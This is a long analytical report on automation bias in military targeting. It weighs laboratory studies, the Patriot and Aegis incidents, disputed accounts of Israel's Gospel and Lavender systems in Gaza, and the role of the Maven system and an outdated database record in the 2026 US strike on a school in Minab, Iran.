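The study is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they catch the computer's mistakes, because it compares their trust in the two sources rather than measuring how many errors they catch. If officers approved 80% of their colleagues' recommendations and 70% of the software's, they would trust the software less but could still approve most of its errors. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce weeks of approving one target after another,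 and some reports from Gaza describe reviews of about 20 seconds.

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia video clips of a stranger approaching or passing friendly troops. The stranger might hold a rifle or a camera, for instance, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the trainees' decisions. The study could have missed a small effect with so few participants, but the researchers think the trainees relied on their own eyes.

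People may be especially sceptical of machines that advise on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none said they had followed it blindly. But people rarely describe their own decisions as blindly following advice, so their statements are weaker evidence than their choices would be.

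### How far expertise protects people

The Australian trainees could see the rifle, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had flashed past. Much intelligence work falls between the two because, as in radiology, a trained person has the evidence but it is ambiguous.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a lot, but even the experts misrated more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions, although they could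 see the images themselves. The sample was small, and a tool that is wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust in a real hospital.

Other studies of experts are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. Three tested experts on tasks from their own jobs and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar work.

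Trained officers will therefore probably resist bad advice better than the volunteers in most experiments, but how much better depends on the job. An officer looking at a clear picture of a tank resembles the Australian trainees. An officer who has to decide whether a man in grainy footage is carrying a rifle or a pipe is more like the radiologists, except that he learns much less often whether he was right.

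### Patriot, Aegis and the USS Vincennes

Armed forces faced these problems long before language models existed. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its software can classify the object by speed, position and electronic signals. In semi-automatic mode a person must then order the launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

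During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in that war, so nearly one in five hit an ally. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on an object the system had misidentified.

A Pentagon advisory board blamed a series of human and machine failures. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita emphasise the Army's part in creating them. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training was largely rote drills, and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to doubt it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained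 crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The US Navy runs a similar system, Aegis, differently. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Navy training material warns them that the equipment may malfunction. The CSET report describes the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human.

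The Navy's approach also failed in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to the CSET report, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

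Accounts differ on why the crew did not act on the correct output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the case as algorithm aversion and write that the crew rejected it. The CSET report, which shares an author with their study, says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the sailors saw the reading and disbelieved it, they needed better reasons to trust Aegis. Such reasons would have made little difference if they never took the reading in, because they would then have needed a clearer display and fewer simultaneous demands.

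Relying on people does not guarantee caution either. A 1991 Navy training manual told crews that if time was short and an aircraft had not sent the correct identification signal, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." That rule would have endangered an airliner with a faulty transponder even if every sailor had followed it perfectly.

These cases cannot show which service had the better approach. A crew defending against ballistic missiles has less time than a ship's crew watching an airliner, and two disasters are too few to compare rates. Both systems follow rules that engineers wrote, so their crews could in principle learn why the system classified an object as it did, which is much harder with a modern neural network.

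### What training and screen design can do

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes has little effect by itself. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples by their share of dark cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People without AI misclassified 4% of those samples. People with the AI misclassified 35% if they had received no warning and 32% if they had. The warning helped more in a later phase, when the error rates were 24% without it and 15% with it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that doctors reading chest X-rays, including experts, have also followed wrong advice after learning that the system was unreliable.

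A more promising approach is to have people judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, found that this made them less likely to accept bad recommendations. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of people matching faces with AI help, recommends further tests of the same idea. But Holbrook's participants also gave their own answer first, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Judging first probably does little to protect people who have no confidence in their own answer.

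In the Israeli study, giving participants more detail about the intelligence removed their preference for human officers. Explanatory features also led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The added detail is an improvement if it helps officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, but if it only makes the software seem more trustworthy, they will approve more of its errors as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research finding that simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make users verify the answer independently.

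Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that armed forces set qualification standards for users, keep the design of controls consistent through upgrades, and revise their procedures as the technology changes. The Patriot case supports the emphasis on procedures, because better-informed operators would still have worked under orders that favoured automatic fire.

Having reviewers write down a judgment before they open the software's recommendation also slows them down. Commanders in a hurry will be tempted to drop that step first, especially after it has turned up few mistakes for months.

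## What does the reporting on Gaza show, and what is disputed?

Israeli officers reportedly dropped most of their checks on target-selection software within weeks of the start of the war in Gaza. This claim comes mainly from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies it. The war began on October 7, 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the deadliest bombing campaigns of this century.

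Most of the reporting concerns three systems. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. "Where's Daddy?" alerts operators when a man marked as a target enters a particular place, usually his family's home. All three are decision support systems, because an officer formally approves each strike.

### The Gospel

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published with the Hebrew news site Local Call in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel processed more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the system produced 100 a day during the 11-day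 war of May 2021.

The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms, one of which searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The Post also reported that an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to the "target bank", a database of approved targets.

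Neither account gives an error rate for the Gospel. The more serious allegation in the 2023 article is about the kinds of target the military chose. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed were "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and government offices. Intelligence sources said the real aim of these strikes was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, and that almost any tower contained something to justify an attack. The military replied that it attacks only military targets. If the sources are right, more accurate software would not have protected the people in those towers, because it would only have been better at finding the one office linked to Hamas.

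### How Lavender reportedly worked

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The Guardian published an article at the same time, but the remarks reproduced in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* match those of +972's sources, so the Guardian and +972 articles do not confirm each other.

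According to the officers, Lavender's developers started with records of people whom Israel already considered members of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or a close relative. The tool described in the lecture used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give a program data on some known members and on a much larger number of people whose status is unknown. The program learns what distinguishes the known members, then looks for the same characteristics in everyone else.

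This method can work if the known cases are typical and someone checks the results, so Human Rights Watch is too harsh on it in general when it says the method relies largely on guesswork. But because nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled people are civilians, the developers can't use them to count false alarms. The known cases were also probably not typical. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas members before the war, so Lavender would have learned mostly from more prominent members and then been used to find junior ones.

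Some of the training examples may also have been mislabelled. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A program trained on rescue workers' phone records as examples of operatives will tend to flag other people with similar calling patterns.

The characteristics that raise a person's score reportedly include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address. These examples come from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200. The book describes a similar "target machine" but doesn't name Lavender. In peacetime, changing phones every few months might be a sign that someone is hiding. But people who have been bombed and displaced often lose or lend their phones and move house, so these changes are much weaker evidence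 that someone is a fighter.

Lavender reportedly combines the features into a score from 1 to 100 for almost everyone in Gaza. Officers choose the threshold above which a person becomes a potential target. B. said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets, and that Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Four of the six officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

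About two weeks into the war, the military reportedly allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For men marked as junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was male, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

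This check could catch a mistake only if the officer heard a woman's voice. The officer would reject the target if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but would approve it if he had given it to his brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that had passed to a son, an older brother or some other man.

B. said he did dozens of these 20-second checks a day. Even 90 of them would take only half an hour, so lack of time doesn't fully explain why they were so short. He may have had plenty of other work, but by his account 20 seconds was enough to do what the rules required.

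Once an officer had approved a man as a target and tracking software had placed him at home, the military checked how many civilians the strike might kill. Three sources said it then bombed junior targets only with unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones. It avoided bombing junior targets in high-rise buildings, where it would have needed a more expensive bomb.

### What the 10% measured

The 10% error figure for Lavender comes from a check the military made before it authorised the system's wider use. Intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it right about 90% of the time. The figure is therefore the share of the list that was wrong, not the share of all civilians who were wrongly flagged. It could not be the latter, because a tenth of Gaza's roughly 600,000 adult men would be about 60,000 people, far more than the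 37,000 on the whole list.

If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The size of the sample adds some uncertainty. With 300 names, for example, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. But there are bigger reasons to doubt the figure:

- **The definition was vague.** The sample reportedly tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries. A checker who counted a police officer as affiliated would record a correct answer, although police officers are normally civilians under the laws of war.
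- **The military checked its own system.** Nobody outside has seen the sample or knows what evidence the checkers used. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, a phone that had changed hands would have misled them too.
- **The threshold moved.** A lower threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so the added names are probably wrong more often. Suppose the sample came from a list of 15,000 names with 10% errors, and officers then added 22,000 names with 25% errors. The full list would contain 7,000 errors, or 19%.

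Israel's own estimates are another reason for doubt. +972's November 2023 article said Israel believed there were about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If Lavender's list of 37,000 people were 90% correct, it would contain 33,300 genuine militants, which is more than Hamas's entire estimated membership. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but so could a loose definition of a militant.

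The 3,700 is not a death toll, because the military never struck many of the people on the list. The officers disagree about how many it did strike. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending at about the time the military approved Lavender's lists. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, officers fed everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking systems. The investigations also don't trace any named person's death to a wrong Lavender score. They describe kinds of mistakes, and the officers who reported these mistakes say that they and their commanders knew about them at the time.

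### "Where's Daddy?" and the civilian count

The tracking software followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them appeared to be at home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool with this tracking function but could not establish other technical details. The group argues that phone location data is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular building.

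The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) describes a November 2023 strike on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike. He survived because he had left, but the strike killed two women.

The clearest evidence of bad software output in Gaza concerns a simple method for estimating how many civilians were in a building, not Lavender or the Gospel. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then assumed that the people in any one building had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector. If 20% of a sector's phones were still active, they would count about three people in a house that had 16 residents before the war.

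The Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City had 16 residents before the war. Relatives then moved in, and the brothers Hazem and Nidal Malaka count 52 people in the house when Israel bombed it on November 16, 2023, killing at least 42. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the formula would have estimated only a handful of people in the house. The phone network across Gaza had also failed several hours earlier. Kingsley does not establish what estimate the officers used, but the case shows how the method goes wrong when it assumes that people are spread out evenly, because people in a war crowd together in the houses that still stand.

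A soldier told The Washington Post about a similar program that displayed a green light when it estimated that no more than a quarter of a building's residents remained. The program did not count children without phones or people whose phones had no power. Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about such estimates from November 2023. Some Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to check the estimates with drones, but the military did little in response for at least several weeks.

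### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military has consistently said that people choose the targets. In a statement of November 2, 2023, it said the Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", with minimal harm to noncombatants. After the Lavender article, it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

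The IDF (2024) published its fullest account on a web page in June of that year and last updated it in October 2026. It says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and that Lavender organises existing information about members of armed groups. According to the page, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are".

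| Question | What officers told reporters | What the military answered |
|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender predict who is a militant? | It scores almost everyone in Gaza | It is a database of existing intelligence |
| Can a Lavender listing alone justify a strike? | In some units it did | No, an analyst must verify every target |
| How many civilians could die in a strike on a junior militant? | Up to 15 or 20 in the first weeks | Commanders assess every strike individually |
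| What did the software do to civilian harm? | It made mass strikes on homes possible | It made targeting more accurate and reduced harm |

The military's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture. The lecturer, an officer, said his team ranked people by their similarity to known militants and set a threshold, though he stressed that humans made the final decisions. The military could mean that the tool in the lecture was not Lavender, or that it had stopped using the tool, but it has not said either. Three people familiar with Lavender also told The Washington Post that it gives each person a score.

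The military and the officers may be describing different things when they discuss the review of targets. The military mostly explains what its rules require, while the officers explain what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts can be true if units ignored the rules or if commanders allowed exceptions in the first weeks. A rule that analysts must verify each target also doesn't show how carefully they did it.

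### What later reporting confirmed

The strongest support for the officers' account came from The New York Times, whose reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and examined dozens of military records. Three officers said some units counted a man as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. The military said this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. Other officers said they confirmed a target only after hearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. At least eight said the amount of checking varied by unit. So +972's account appears accurate for some units but not for the whole military.

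The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people and reported that the checks had weakened. Officers had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no confirmation. Another interviewee thought one was reasonable in wartime and objected only that "sometimes they cut all the work". The Post reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, much longer than B.'s 20 seconds.

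An invented example shows why the second source matters. Suppose each source mistakenly confirms one wrong name in four, and the sources err independently. If 3,700 people are wrongly listed, all of them would stay on the list without any check, 925 would stay if one source had to confirm each name, and about 230 would stay if two did.

The Post also reported doubts inside Unit 8200. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic-language software did not understand important slang. Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings. Reports to senior commanders did not specify whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, much as the report on the Chinese ship did not disclose the chatbot's role.

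The limit on civilian deaths is now the best-documented part of the reporting. +972's sources had said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, though B. said the number briefly fell to five. The Times found the order, issued at 1 p.m. on October 7, that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit was often zero, sometimes five, and rarely ten or more. From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after October 7 but said it had followed the law.

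These accounts have weaknesses. Most of the sources are anonymous, partly because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, and readers can't tell whether some of them spoke to more than one outlet. Soldiers who disliked what they saw may also be more willing to talk. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the claims unless Israel gives them access to its systems.

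### Commercial models and intercepted calls

In February 2025 an Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), reported that Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen sharply after October 7. It said the military uses AI to search intercepted communications for suspicious speech or behaviour, and that faulty data can cause the systems to make errors. A later AP story in Fortune puts the growth in the military's use of commercial AI at nearly 200 times, and says the military transcribes and translates intercepted material on Microsoft's cloud service and can then compare the results with its own targeting systems. A mistranslation could therefore affect the choice of a target. The growth figure is weak evidence of how often this happens, since the military uses the same products for other work.

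Unit 8200 has also built its own language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian from March 2025, reports one source's estimate that the model's training data contained about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from Palestinians' phone calls and messages. Existing models handled the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the spoken dialects, and OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its model. The unit was still training its model in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether anyone was using it yet.

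Training on real conversations should reduce the errors with slang that the internal audit found, but other errors would remain. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said officers could ask such a model whether two people had ever met. He also warned that language models hallucinate, and a false yes could raise the suspicion score of someone who had never met a militant.

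In the West Bank, the Israeli military already uses smaller language models to find people to arrest. The intelligence sources who discussed the West Bank worried more about the number of arrests than about accuracy. Israel can hold Palestinians there without charge for renewable periods of six months, and several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough. When the standard for arrest is that low, a model that correctly identifies every angry remark will lead to more people being imprisoned than one that misses half of them.

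### Faulty tool, trusting users or permissive policy

People who accept most of this reporting still disagree about what caused the civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch puts much of the blame on the tools, which it says rest on faulty data and rough approximations. Its researchers found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of an Israeli military website, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Six officers told The New York Times that the databases of suspected militants were also sometimes out of date. This evidence supports the critics' premise that the tools make mistakes in the field. But Human Rights Watch acknowledges that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how the military combined them with other intelligence.

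Others emphasise the users' trust in the software. B. said officers at first checked that the machine "didn't get confused", and checked less once it seemed to be right most of the time. That resembles the automation bias that researchers have found in laboratories. But the officers also said they had to treat Lavender's decision almost as an order. A soldier whose commander tells him he need not look at the evidence may skip it even if he doesn't trust the software. One source said mistakes "were treated statistically", which means the officers expected errors and accepted them. Training soldiers to question the software would do little to change that, because the fault was in the instructions.

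The policy explanation is that commanders decided to kill many more people and the software helped them do it. Several experts made this argument to +972 Magazine in April 2024. "The problem is what the AI lets militaries do," said Brian Merchant, a technology journalist. In the November 2023 article, an intelligence source said that when a three-year-old girl dies in her home, someone in the army has decided that her death was acceptable.

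A simple calculation supports this view. One officer gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. If the military bombs 100 houses of that size using a list that is 10% wrong, it kills 90 militants and the 900 civilians who lived with them. It also kills ten men it wrongly took for militants and the 100 people who lived with those men. Of the 1,010 civilians killed, 110 die because of Lavender's errors. With a perfect list, the military would kill 100 militants and still kill 1,000 civilians.

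The timing of events and the differences between units also suggest that commanders mattered more than the software. The order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths came within hours of the Hamas attack, about two weeks before the military reportedly approved Lavender's lists. The military bombed about 540 targets a day in the first five days of the war and about 410 a day over the following 30, so the bombing was fastest before the lists were approved. Units with access to the same databases also applied very different standards of proof.

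The tools also affected how many people Israel could target, and how quickly. In earlier wars, officers had to build a case by hand against each person they wanted to kill at home, which was practical for a few dozen senior commanders. In this war, Israel decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, and B. said it did not know who the junior members were. Without AI, the military could have adopted that policy but could hardly have produced tens of thousands of names in a few weeks. The Washington Post's sources likewise said the Gospel let the bombing continue uninterrupted after the target bank ran low.

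Gaza is therefore weaker evidence for the unreliability argument than critics often assume. It supports the premise about volume, because software greatly increased the number of people the military could attack. But according to the sources, many people died because officers bombed houses they knew had families inside, not because of a mistake, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed that.

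### The legal defence

The Israeli military's legal position does not depend on the software being right every time. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF argued that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and that a commander's assessment of civilian harm is judged legally by the information available before the strike, "not on the basis of its results in hindsight". A commander who took feasible precautions and reasonably believed that a man was a fighter has not broken the law just because the man turns out to have been a civilian.

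Human Rights Watch replies that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, and that a score based on his contacts and habits cannot overturn that presumption. The law sets no percentage for how sure a commander must be. A Lavender score might therefore be a legitimate reason to start investigating someone, as the Israeli military says it is. An officer who ordered a strike based on the score alone would have a much weaker defence. The legal argument therefore depends on whether analysts really examined each case, which is disputed.

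Lawyers with military experience differ in their assessments. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that Western armies must adopt AI to keep up with rivals such as China. He called it a "game-changer" for pace but did not think it was one for quality. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, was worried by an October 8, 2023, order that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Israeli officials described the number as a precautionary cap, but Schmitt told The New York Times that officers might read it as a quota. The military removed the limit two days later, leaving officers free to approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

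The military could support its claim that the tools reduced civilian harm by comparing its estimates before strikes with the number of people who died. But 11 officers involved in choosing targets said its reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

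## What role did AI play in the Minab school strike?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake appears to have begun with a database record that still listed the building as part of a naval base years after it had become a school. The record was older than Project Maven, so Maven did not create the error. People disagree about how much the Maven Smart System, and the speed it made possible, contributed to the failure to catch the error before the strike.

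### How Maven gets from data to a strike

The Maven Smart System puts information from many sources on one map. These sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command was using 179 data sources with the system in 2024, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting such data and 3% analysing it.

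In Maven, image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target, which a user can accept or reject. For a selected target, Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. This used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. The old method was slow, but each transfer may have given someone another chance to notice a mistake.

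With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but its evidence is about speed and staff numbers.

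The school probably did not enter this process through a yellow box. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti's sources said the naval compound in Minab would have been a "deliberate target", meaning a fixed site that planners choose in advance, from a list the military has built over decades.

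### The strike and the number of dead

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the attack, reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school that morning, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The first missile struck at about 10 a.m. and destroyed roughly half of one building, Iran International reported. Teachers gathered the surviving children in the prayer hall and called their parents. A second missile then hit the hall, killing many of the children and some parents who had come to collect them. Iranian officials say a third missile struck the school.

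The missiles were Tomahawks, which no country in the war other than the United States is known to have. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact or whether the US military had programmed all the missiles in advance. Nobody has answered that publicly.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Later counts are lower. Airwars (2026) identified victims by name and recorded at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156, including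 120 children.

The figure of 157 has the best support because Airwars can name the dead it counts, though a count by name is a minimum. A UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died in total. State media had used the same number for children alone, so its meaning may have changed as people repeated it.

### The outdated record and the missed note

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school painted its walls blue and pink, marked out a sports field and had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the US military's target databases, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central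 Command reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking whether it was current.

One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so commanders never received the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting the record.

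The military reportedly used pictures that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. A 2018 satellite image already showed a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, a careful look at even the old pictures might have revealed a school.

Both databases, MIDB and MARS, also carried warnings that information needed updating before use, according to Harici. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

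A general warning about old data is a weak safeguard if it appears on hundreds of records, because it doesn't help analysts find the one where a school has replaced a barracks. But it gives commanders a reason to check them all. At half an hour each, comparing 1,000 sites with a recent satellite picture and a public map would take 500 hours, or one working day for 63 people. Some sites contain many buildings and would take longer, but the military had kept a list of fixed Iranian targets for decades and could have started checking long before February.

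Other safeguards were also weak or missing. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike.

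### The unpublished inquiry

By March 11, a preliminary military assessment had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon then assigned a formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. In July, Cohen reported that Central Command had held the report ever since and let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed. The military also had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the intelligence on a noteworthy strike.

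A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that third stage. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Another of Cohen's sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time. Meanwhile, commanders were ordering strikes in Iran without the lessons from the interviews, which might have helped them avoid similar mistakes.

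In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on November 3. The findings were still unreleased on November 26, 2026, according to O'Connor. The public account of the inquiry therefore depends on leaks, mostly from anonymous officials. President Donald Trump has said he doubts there can be "a conclusive report".

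### People, software or negligence?

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame those who gathered the intelligence and reviewed the images. They say that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human team, and that even a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials likewise told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause.

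A chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the school, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. Early suspicion had fallen on Claude, and The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Claude does not directly create targets, as the Times also reports.

Albergotti's sources are persuasive about where the error began. Their claim that AI would have avoided it is weaker, because it is based on what software could do, not on how the military used it. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would normally have software compare old and new images of a site only if they had noticed something odd, so the software would not examine a site that nobody doubted.

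Later reporting also attributed a larger role to Maven. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day. They said some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that preparing target lists had taken minutes instead of the hours it once took. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. If that is right, their automation bias took the form of an error of omission.

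These leaks seem to conflict with CNN's report that commanders ignored warnings, but both could be true. The databases may have contained warnings that many records were old, while Maven gave no sign that this record contradicted recent pictures. The commanders who dismissed the general warnings may also have been different people from the staff who trusted Maven.

Critics of military AI see this combination of speed and trust as the failure they warned about. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that "mistakes will be made" as a result. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in old DIA labels without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the mistake by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. An officer who sees a site on a ranked list with a proposed weapon may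 assume that someone has checked it recently.

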